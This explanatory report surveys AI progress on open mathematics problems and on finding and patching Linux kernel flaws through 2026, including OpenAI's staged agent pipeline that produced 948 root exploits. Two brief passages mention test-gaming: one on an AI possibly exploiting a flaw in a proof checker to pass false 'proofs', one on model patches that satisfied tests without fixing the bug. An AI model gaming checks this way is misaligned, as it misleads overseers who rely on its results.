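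| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 of 42, gold | Problems in English, normal time limit | The IMO's own markers |
| IMO 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 of 42, gold | Problems in English, normal time limit | Three former IMO medallists |
| Putnam 2024 | DeepSeekMath-V2 (DeepSeek), November 2025 | 118 of 120 | No time limit, almost a year after the contest | DeepSeek |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver (Axiom) | 12 of 12 problems | Eight within the contest's time limit, the rest over the following days | Lean |

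The seven-point rise in score between the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads understates how much AI improved. In 2024 the systems missed gold by one point, but they had far more time than the students and needed people to rewrite the questions. In 2025 two general language models worked from the same exam paper as the students and wrote ordinary proofs within the same two 4.5-hour sessions. The pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes this as matching the world's best secondary school students. Both models failed on the sixth and hardest problem.

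In late 2025, DeepSeek's model became the first to match the best Putnam entrants, whose top score in 2024 was 90 points. The problems and solutions had already been online for months, so they could have been in its training data. AxiomProver's result from December 2025 is better evidence because it started on the day of the contest. The eight proofs it finished in time had no help from online discussion of the problems, though its last few came after that discussion had begun.

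### The first research problems

Many people tested whether AI could go beyond contests by trying it on the open problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists them on a website. The problems are short and precise, and range from famous conjectures to questions that Erdős mentioned once and nobody followed up.

The first big announcement was a mistake. In October 2025, OpenAI staff wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. The literature search was useful, but the model had proved nothing new.

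Real solutions followed within months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, and Harmonic's system Aristotle translated it into Lean. Later that year, GPT-5.4 Pro solved problem 1196, which was harder to dismiss as neglected. The problem is about *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related Erdős conjecture for his doctorate, said the new proof was from "The Book", Erdős's joking name for a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

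When AI is tested on lists of old problems, a solution may already exist in the literature, and people tend to hear only about the successes. First Proof, a test that eleven mathematicians set in February 2026, avoided both weaknesses. They took ten questions from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted the questions with the answers encrypted and released the key about a week later.

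The best public models solved two of the ten problems when the organisers tried them. OpenAI attempted all ten with an internal model and light human supervision. The company first thought six of its answers were probably right, but later dropped one. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, worked without human help and offered answers to six problems. Most of the experts DeepMind consulted accepted all six, though they disagreed about one. Together the two systems solved eight of the ten problems, but only three of those were solved by both. So in early 2026, AI could do many of the smaller tasks that make up a research paper, but it was hard to predict which ones.

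In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ pairs. A carefully scaled square grid does a little better, and Erdős conjectured that nothing does much better than the grid, meaning that for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. The model showed that for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ there are arrangements, with as many points as one likes, that exceed this limit. Most people who worked on the question had believed the conjecture, and nobody had found a counterexample in 80 years.

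### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a breakdown in which some quantity, such as the speed, grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that singularities can occur. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) included a written proof and a version in Lean.

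According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

How far the agents reached the result on their own is disputed. Willison (2026) summarises the dispute in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying related problems for almost a year with the help of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and had a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI wrote that it launched its agents after hearing rumours on September 1 that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had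 trained on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into its coding tool. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but got no answer about training. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

Even if the model never saw the drafts, the rumours helped. A researcher who hears that somebody has just solved a problem knows it is worth a large effort, which is normally one of the hardest things to know. The dispute doesn't affect the proof, which Lean has checked.

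Buckmaster and Alpöge went further on November 20. OpenAI's singularity occurs in a fluid pushed by an outside force, which the prize rules allow, but theirs occurs without one. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls their result stronger.

### Hundreds of results in one day

Four weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* counts 377 results. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. Almost all the results came from a single simple prompt.

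They also report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and had something to publish on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and proved special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. The chance of solving any one problem is low, but at that price a lab can afford to try thousands.

Lean had verified complete proofs for 42% of the problems, and OpenAI promised to add more. Mathematicians had to check the others by reading the papers. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. They also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems.

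The most admired result was about prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

and extends to almost all complex numbers $s$. The points where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all of these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, puts every one of them exactly on the middle line, at 1/2. Before October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edges of this strip. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none lies below 1/8 either, so the result clears a quarter of the strip.

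A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number $x$. For $x = 10^{24}$, there are about $1.8\times10^{22}$. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the new theorem limits the formula's error to about $x^{7/8}$, or $10^{21}$ here, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about $x^{1/2}$, or $10^{12}$. The October result is therefore much weaker than the full hypothesis, but the mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought it "complete science fiction". The formal statement takes only nine lines of Lean and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended theorem. Unlike most of the release, this proof did not come from the usual three-hour procedure, and it probably took far more computing.

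The model also produced a 62-page proof that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. David Hilbert asked in 1900 for a method of deciding this for whole numbers, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that none exists. The question for fractions stayed open, since an equation such as $2x=1$ can have a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers. The obvious approach was to use equations to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions and then apply the 1970 theorem, but nobody could find suitable equations. The model's proof avoids this obstacle. It relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10, so it was then less certain than the theorem about primes.

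Some of the results have little direct use. One is a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which phones and medical scanners constantly use to split signals into their frequencies. The standard method takes about $n\log n$ steps for $n$ measurements, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to very slightly less than 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to deploy the new method soon and knows of no immediate application for any of the 372, but he expects applications once people understand the new ideas.

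### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The next big result came from theoretical computer science. In the problem 3-SAT, one is given a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and must decide whether any choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all of them. With $n$ letters there are $2^n$ choices. Methods faster than trying them all have existed for decades, but their worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero.

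OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in work released on October 26, 2026, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

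If the hypothesis were true, adding some fixed number of letters would always be enough to double the work. With the new algorithm, the number of extra letters needed to double the work grows with the size of the problem. This doesn't make 3-SAT easy. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, for example, would refute the hypothesis but still outgrow $n^2$, $n^{10}$ and every other fixed power of $n$. The most famous question in the field, P versus NP, is whether 3-SAT can be solved in time that stays within some fixed power of $n$, and it remains open.

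Computer scientists had also used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and the refutation removed the support for those arguments. The problems may still be hard, but a different argument is needed to show it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website on November 20, 2026, saying he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The note did not contain the proof. His attempts to get a readable version from Claude had run to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code, which is 17 million lines long. Williams thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

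No one could read that much code in a working lifetime, so the proof had to be checked by machine. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. The communities worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier for cases like this.

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it.
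2. Does the code run? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a similar-looking one? Volunteers isolated Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was identical to what the code proves.
4. Could a bug in Lean let a false proof through? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they can't accept a false one, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

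The fourth check matters more for AI than for a human author, because a system that makes a vast number of attempts against a checker might stumble on a flaw and produce "proofs" that exploit it. Fooling several unrelated checkers with one file would be much harder. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an export containing only the proof, so that no hidden program in the code could interfere.

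Alpöge's code proves a more general version of the hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a family of functions like zeta, but the certificate is for the original hypothesis.

Alpöge's expertise guided Claude through many rounds of attempts that gradually came closer to a proof. For this reason, Quanta Magazine contrasts the proof with OpenAI's October release. Alpöge wrote that towards the end he could no longer keep up with Claude, and that he was publishing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. An expert therefore seems to have been essential earlier on but not in the last part of the work, though his account is the only evidence for this.

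A proof can be checked without being understood. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, places the claimed proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Alpöge expects others to simplify it a great deal. Torres also mentions a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human, Alessandro Masullo, which appeared online the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in that draft.

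### Counting the open problems that fell

In December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, either by AI or by people who relied on it heavily. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four.

Counterexamples, which sometimes need only a long search, were a minority of AI's results in two counts. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues found that 78 of 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

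Ranking problems by mentions favours those with a fixed name, since a search can't easily find a question that every paper words differently. It also favours statements that people use as assumptions. Thousands of papers prove something "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" without working on the hypothesis, and the same goes for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The ranking therefore measures how much attention a problem gets, which is related to its importance but is a poor guide to its difficulty.

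One result can also resolve several related problems. A proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis settles the original one and several well-known weaker conjectures, and refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refutes its "strong" version. If such problems are listed separately, the 32 resolutions represent fewer than 32 separate advances. Human results overlap in the same way, so this probably explains little of the difference from earlier years. Even if half of the 32 were by-products of the other half, 16 in six months would be four times the old record for a year.

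The sample is also far from random, because AI companies target famous problems, and OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem. We therefore can't conclude that AI can solve about a third of all open problems. The October figure of 6% complete solutions is probably a better guide to what one model could do at modest cost, although those 4,000 problems weren't a random sample either.

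A different ranking gives a similar impression. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two is more important. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 problems, or 18%, in the October release alone. This list has its own bias, because it reflects the judgments of AI models, some of them OpenAI's.

### What remained open, and what people still did

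In late November 2026, four of the seven Millennium problems were still wholly or partly open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the "mass gap" half of the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from particle physics. OpenAI had published partial results on Hodge and on Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer.

Progress was also slower on some less famous questions. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, and its *rank* measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and Quanta Magazine presented the race as an example of AI's current limits.

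People still chose nearly all the problems. OpenAI's staff picked the 4,000, and the First Proof team picked its ten. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, the mathematician Anderson (2026) describes the usual method with some irony. Someone finds an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, pastes it into a chatbot, perhaps adds a word of encouragement, and waits an hour or two. That person contributes little, but relies on the taste of whoever posed the problem.

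The supply of good problems may run short. Tao (2026) compares this to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea. Anyone can produce endless open questions, such as what a very distant digit of pi is, but people would learn nothing from the vast majority. Good problems are rare, and AI is using them up faster than people replace them.

Many of the methods came from people too. Roman Sauer, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

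## What has AI done in finding Linux kernel flaws since?

In 2017 Google set up syzbot, a service that continuously runs the fuzzer syzkaller on the Linux kernel and emails new crashes to the kernel's developers. A year later Dmitry Vyukov, who created syzkaller, gave a talk called "Syzbot and the Tale of Thousand Kernel Bugs". By the early 2020s developers had fixed several thousand. So computers were already finding kernel bugs in large numbers when researchers answered the 2019 survey. Since then, the kinds of flaws they can find and the amount of other work they can do have changed.

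A fuzzer has to run the code, so it can't test a driver for hardware that the test machine lacks. It also detects a bug only if something visibly goes wrong, such as a crash or an illegal use of memory. If a function deletes a file without checking that the user is allowed to, it runs without error and a fuzzer won't flag it. Someone reading the source code might spot the omission at once if all the neighbouring functions make the check.

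The fuzzer's report also describes a crash but not its cause, so a developer still has to work out what went wrong, whether an attacker could use it and how to fix it. This work was piling up even without AI. In March 2026, a reader of the Linux news site LWN described a backlog of syzbot reports and an old habit of presenting ordinary bugs as security bugs so that somebody would look at them (hailfinger, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*).

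A language model can attempt all of these steps. It can read code for hardware that the researchers don't own, compare what a function does with what its name and comments suggest it should do, judge how serious a mistake is, and draft a fix. Fuzzers remain useful because running code is a good way to check suspicions that came from reading it.

### From planted flaws to real ones

In August 2023, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to its all-machine Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. The organisers planted flaws in real open source projects, and the competing systems could use commercial language models. The Linux kernel was one of five projects in the semifinal of August 2024. DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. Seven systems working without human help found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA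 put the average cost at about $152 per task. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined language models with fuzzing and symbolic execution, so the contest doesn't show how well language models find flaws by reading code alone.

By then the security researcher Sean Heelan had already tested that on the kernel. In May 2025 he was trying out OpenAI's model o3 on ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a use-after-free there by hand and wanted to know whether o3 could find it too. Heelan explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that this was a good test because the flaw is not trivial. To find it, a reader has to follow several paths through the code and notice that some leave freed memory in use.

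Given about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and raised 28 false alarms. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs, but its output also described a second use-after-free flaw that Heelan had not known about. The second flaw was at most about four years old, since ksmbd was added to the kernel in 2021.

Heelan gave o3 no tools, so it worked from the text of the code alone, which is close to what the 2019 survey's vulnerability question described. But he picked the code, wrote the instructions and went through the output of a hundred runs, so this was still a long way from a machine searching the kernel by itself.

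Less than a year later, people were doing much less of the work. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, told a security conference in early 2026 that he had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to find several kernel flaws that attackers could have exploited over a network. He said that he had never found a flaw of this kind before, and that with language models he now had "a bunch". One had been in the kernel for 23 years, so about a decade of testing with syzkaller had missed it. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, the agent needed surprisingly little oversight.

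In April 2026 Anthropic described flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, had found in widely used software. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was 27 and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. On Linux, the model also independently built working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic said that people without security expertise could use the model to find and exploit sophisticated flaws.

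A flaw called Copy Fail became public later that month. It dated from 2017. On most major versions of Linux, it let anyone with an account take over the machine using a 732-byte script. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, wrote that an AI system called Xint Code had found the flaw in about an hour from a single prompt. Xint Code comes from Theori, the security company that took third place in the AI Cyber Challenge.

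The single prompt makes the human contribution look smaller than it was. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, had first decided that a promising place to search was the way the kernel's cryptography code handles certain data. Knowing where to look takes experience and greatly narrows the search.

Another flaw with the same effect, Fragnesia, followed in May. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) credits several AI tools, including Claude Mythos, with the discovery. That source is an AI-generated summary, so this attribution is less certain than the others.

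### What the maintainers saw

People publicise their best finds but rarely their false alarms, while kernel maintainers, the developers who review changes to the kernel, see both. One maintainer, Willy Tarreau, gave figures for the kernel's private security mailing list in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in April. The list received two or three reports a week around 2024, rising to about ten a week over the following year. Tarreau attributed the whole increase to "AI slop", or worthless machine-written reports. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

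Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, described the same change in March. He had also tried a very simple prompt, according to *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026), and got 60 possible bugs with suggested fixes. About 40 of the fixes were usable and the rest were wrong. In Heelan's first test ten months earlier, false alarms had outnumbered correct reports by more than three to one. The two tests are too different for a precise comparison, because Heelan was looking for one security flaw and Kroah-Hartman for bugs of any kind. Still, the improvement fits what Tarreau saw on the mailing list.

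Developers are also fixing more flaws. The kernel team gives each fixed flaw that might affect security a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman published a graph of how many CVE numbers each kernel version had. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that versions 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 each. The count was around 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2. The "nearly 2,000" in many headlines was a projection of this trend, and TechSpot expected that version 7.3 might exceed it.

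Developers fixed these flaws during each version's development, and many were old, so the graph doesn't mean that new kernels are three times as dangerous. When someone asked Kroah-Hartman about this, he replied "Fixed", according to the Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026).

Kroah-Hartman only hinted at the cause, joking that some random tools seemed to have become a little better at finding bugs in recent months. A few CVE entries are more explicit. The same Russian report lists four flaws in a driver for Intel's graphics chips that were found by "AI-assisted static analysis", in which AI helps examine the code without running it. Intel's security staff then confirmed them.

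Reports to the private security list grew more than tenfold in about two years, from two or three a week to between 35 and 70, while CVEs per version roughly tripled. The growth rates can differ because most kernel fixes never pass through the list, and several people can report the same flaw.

### OpenAI's search in October 2026

The biggest jump in the number of serious flaws found came from a single experiment in October 2026, when OpenAI ran an unreleased computer security model on the Linux kernel. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports that the run validated 948 different *local privilege escalation* flaws and generated patches for them. The model usage cost $1.2 million.

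A local privilege escalation flaw lets someone with limited access to a computer, such as an ordinary user account or a program already running on it, gain full control, known on Linux as root access. Because the attacker needs that limited access first, these flaws are less dangerous than the ones Carlini found, which attackers can exploit remotely. They matter most when strangers share a machine, as cloud customers often do, or when an attacker has already broken into one account.

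The search ran in stages, each with its own group of AI agents. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes them in plain terms:

1. Scout agents went through millions of lines of code and picked out the parts most worth examining.
2. Analyst agents read those parts closely and flagged logic that looked wrong.
3. Triage agents started isolated virtual machines (simulated computers) and tried to trigger each suspected flaw there.
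4. Exploit agents tested whether an attacker could use the flaw to gain root access despite the kernel's modern defences.

The system then drafted patches for people to review. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number remaining at each step.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws examined | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a virtual machine | 1,724 |
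| Working attacks that gave root access | 1,169 |
| Distinct privilege escalation flaws | 948 |

About a quarter of the suspected flaws failed at the first test, so even this model was often wrong when it only read the code. The later steps make the final figure convincing. The virtual machines ran a standard version of Linux with its protections on, and OpenAI did not weaken them to help the agents. Whether an attack gains root access can be checked directly, so, as with a proof that Lean accepts, nobody has to trust the model's opinion of its own work. OpenAI then compared the attacks and the fixes they called for, to avoid counting variants of one flaw as several.

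In an earlier run, in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct flaws of this type for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October model found 5.7 times as many at about $1,280 each, even though developers had spent the three months between runs repairing the kernel.

Part of that increase came from October's budget, which was 2.4 times as large and would have paid for about 390 flaws at July's price per flaw. The rest came from finding 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar, through a better model, a better pipeline or both. The true improvement is probably larger, since each further flaw should be harder to find than the last. These prices exclude the engineers' time and the cost of training the models.

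Radar Digital reports that after ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation and 299 were under public discussion. Those groups total at most 403, so at least 545 flaws had no fix, no patch in preparation and no public discussion. The figures don't show how many flaws were public before the run began. Some of the discussion may have started with OpenAI's own reports, and some came from developers who had found the same flaws independently.

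OpenAI's model had written a patch for each flaw it found, but the kernel's developers had accepted fixes for only about 6% of them. Some news coverage, such as *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026), gave the impression that all of the flaws had been fixed. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches, giving priority to the most serious problems, and its researchers had to review results before forwarding them.

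### Do the counts exaggerate?

The kernel team assigns CVE numbers very freely, which is one reason for caution. It explains in the Linux kernel documentation that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not obvious when the bug is fixed, so the team is "overly cautious" and assigns numbers to a great many bug fixes. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that the team published 432 CVEs in two days in July 2026. According to TechSpot, the vast majority of kernel CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features that hardly anyone uses.

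A writer on LWN defended the policy, arguing that the team assigns as few CVE numbers as possible, and only to flaws that pose a possible risk to security. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because a great many kernel bugs pose a possible risk. A CVE count is therefore a poor measure of how many dangerous flaws there are.

Generous labelling can't easily explain the increase, though. The kernel team took over the numbering in February 2024, and version 6.9 came out that May, so the team was already numbering flaws for every version on Kroah-Hartman's graph. Labelling also doesn't affect OpenAI's figure, because each of the 948 flaws came with a working attack.

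*Documentation* (2026), a patch Tarreau sent to the Linux kernel mailing list in May 2026, proposed new guidance for people reporting bugs. He wrote that automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, but that most should be "reported as regular bugs". Weeks earlier he had called most reports on the security list correct. Both can be true, since a report can describe a real bug that is of no use to an attacker.

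Duplicates inflate the number of reports as well. Tarreau said that every day two people were now finding the same bug with different tools, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, this was because people ran the same AI tools on the same code and reported the results privately, where nobody could see what others had sent. Maintainers then spent their time pointing people to fixes that were weeks old.

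Torvalds concluded that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". Under the kernel's rules, people should now report such bugs in public, directly to the maintainer responsible, with a tested way to reproduce them. By the same argument, if two researchers with ordinary tools find a flaw in the same week, a criminal with those tools could find it too.

Duplicate reports have little effect on the totals for fixed or distinct flaws, because a repaired flaw doesn't normally get a new CVE number each time somebody reports it, and OpenAI removed duplicates from its own count. They might still be a sign that findable flaws are running out. Tarreau hoped so. He suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, so developers might be clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, agreed, but added that this depends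 on checking new code just as thoroughly before it enters the kernel.

OpenAI's two runs suggest that many flaws were still undiscovered. If nearly all of them had been found by the summer, the October model could not have found 948. A better model can also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so a fall in new reports might only reflect the limits of the current tools.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

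The most serious objection is that a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and AI has so far sped up finding more than fixing. The count of 61 merged fixes was taken after only ten days, too early to indicate much about the final outcome. A new kernel version appears every nine or ten weeks, and at version 7.2's rate developers fix about 160 CVEs a week. At that rate, the other 887 flaws in OpenAI's list would take between five and six weeks if the developers did nothing else. But they have a lot of other work, and a flaw with a working attack may need more care than an average CVE.

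AI-written patches may not remove the bottleneck, because a patch can look right and still fail. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws, including Copy Fail. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the software behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed off only some of the dangerous paths, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying mistake.

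This result is probably too pessimistic a guide to kernel patches in general. The six flaws were unusually difficult, whereas Kroah-Hartman's experiment covered ordinary bugs, and about two thirds of its patches were right. OpenAI also used a newer model in October. But even at a success rate of two thirds, someone has to read every patch, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are wrong.

People therefore remained part of the process in late 2026. In Patch the Planet, the programme that OpenAI started in June to help open source projects, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits confirm the strongest findings by hand. AI saves time earlier in the work. OpenAI's *Patch the planet* describes a testing setup that took less than a day to build with the company's GPT-5.5-Cyber model and would normally have taken Trail of Bits several weeks. Torvalds also asked people who find bugs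 with AI to understand them and write a patch before sending anything. Kroah-Hartman already works this way with his own bug-finding machine, the "Clanker T1000", and takes responsibility for each fix he submits.

There are signs that fixing has begun to catch up. In November, Torvalds said that AI fixes accounted for most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. Earlier in the year, maintainers had also removed dozens of flaws by deleting a batch of outdated drivers and all of the kernel's support for ISDN, a digital telephone standard from the 1980s.

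A fix in the kernel's source code protects a machine only once it is installed there. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the popular Linux version Ubuntu, moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates in September 2026 because AI was finding so many bugs. Machine owners then have to install the updates. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, thinks that reviewing each kernel flaw separately is becoming impractical, and has suggested updating every machine weekly instead. He acknowledged that large organisations would struggle to do this, because they test updates at length before installing them and have contracts to honour.

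## How wrong were the forecasts, and did they all err the same way?

Respondents in 2016 predicted dates for the mathematics milestones that were decades too late, but their dates for several game and robotics milestones were too early. They came fairly close on how many of the 32 tasks AI would be able to do within ten years. The 2019 forecast for finding a serious software flaw was about right. All of these verdicts depend on when AI reached each milestone, and the milestones' wording often allows more than one date.

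### Has AI reached the milestones?

The Putnam milestone was to "perform as well as the best human entrants". DeepSeek's model did that in November 2025, though with no time limit and with the solutions already online. A month later, AxiomProver competed without solutions already online. The eight answers it finished in time are worth 80 points, slightly below the best student's score of 90 the year before. By July 2026, a top score under full contest conditions was almost certainly feasible. Several AI systems got perfect marks at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post that checks its author's own AI forecasts for the year.

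The theorem milestone is harder to judge. OpenAI's October release included about 234 fully solved problems, nearly all from one simple prompt, so "routinely" and "autonomously" both seem to apply. Most of the results may not be good enough for a top journal, but if only one in ten were, the release would still include about 23 such theorems.

The question also included "generating the theorems to prove", and OpenAI's staff had picked the problems, so on a strict reading AI has not publicly reached this milestone. The model proved special cases of many problems it couldn't solve in full, and presumably chose which cases to try, but that is still far from deciding which question in a field deserves a paper.

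A January 2026 forecast in Planned Obsolescence was similarly hard to judge. It gave AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch and within the year, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. Planned Obsolescence called the outcome ambiguous and the forecast "beaten in spirit". The readers' objection matters less for the 2016 question, which was about proving theorems and didn't mention writing them up.

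The 2023 question about long-standing problems is easier to judge, because the October release fits its wording closely. OpenAI gave a model a list of open problems and a short prompt, and the model solved some that had been open for decades. On a lenient reading of the question, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 already counts. The Navier–Stokes proof in September fits less well, even though the question named the Millennium problems, because OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents and the question ruled out further human input.

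In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 described a kernel security flaw that Sean Heelan had not known about. This meets the 2019 milestone on a lenient reading, and an earlier find in some other program would only make the date earlier. Heelan chose the code and went through a hundred runs of output, so a strict reader may doubt that the machine "primarily" found the flaw. Nicholas Carlini's finds in early 2026 remove that doubt because they took little oversight.

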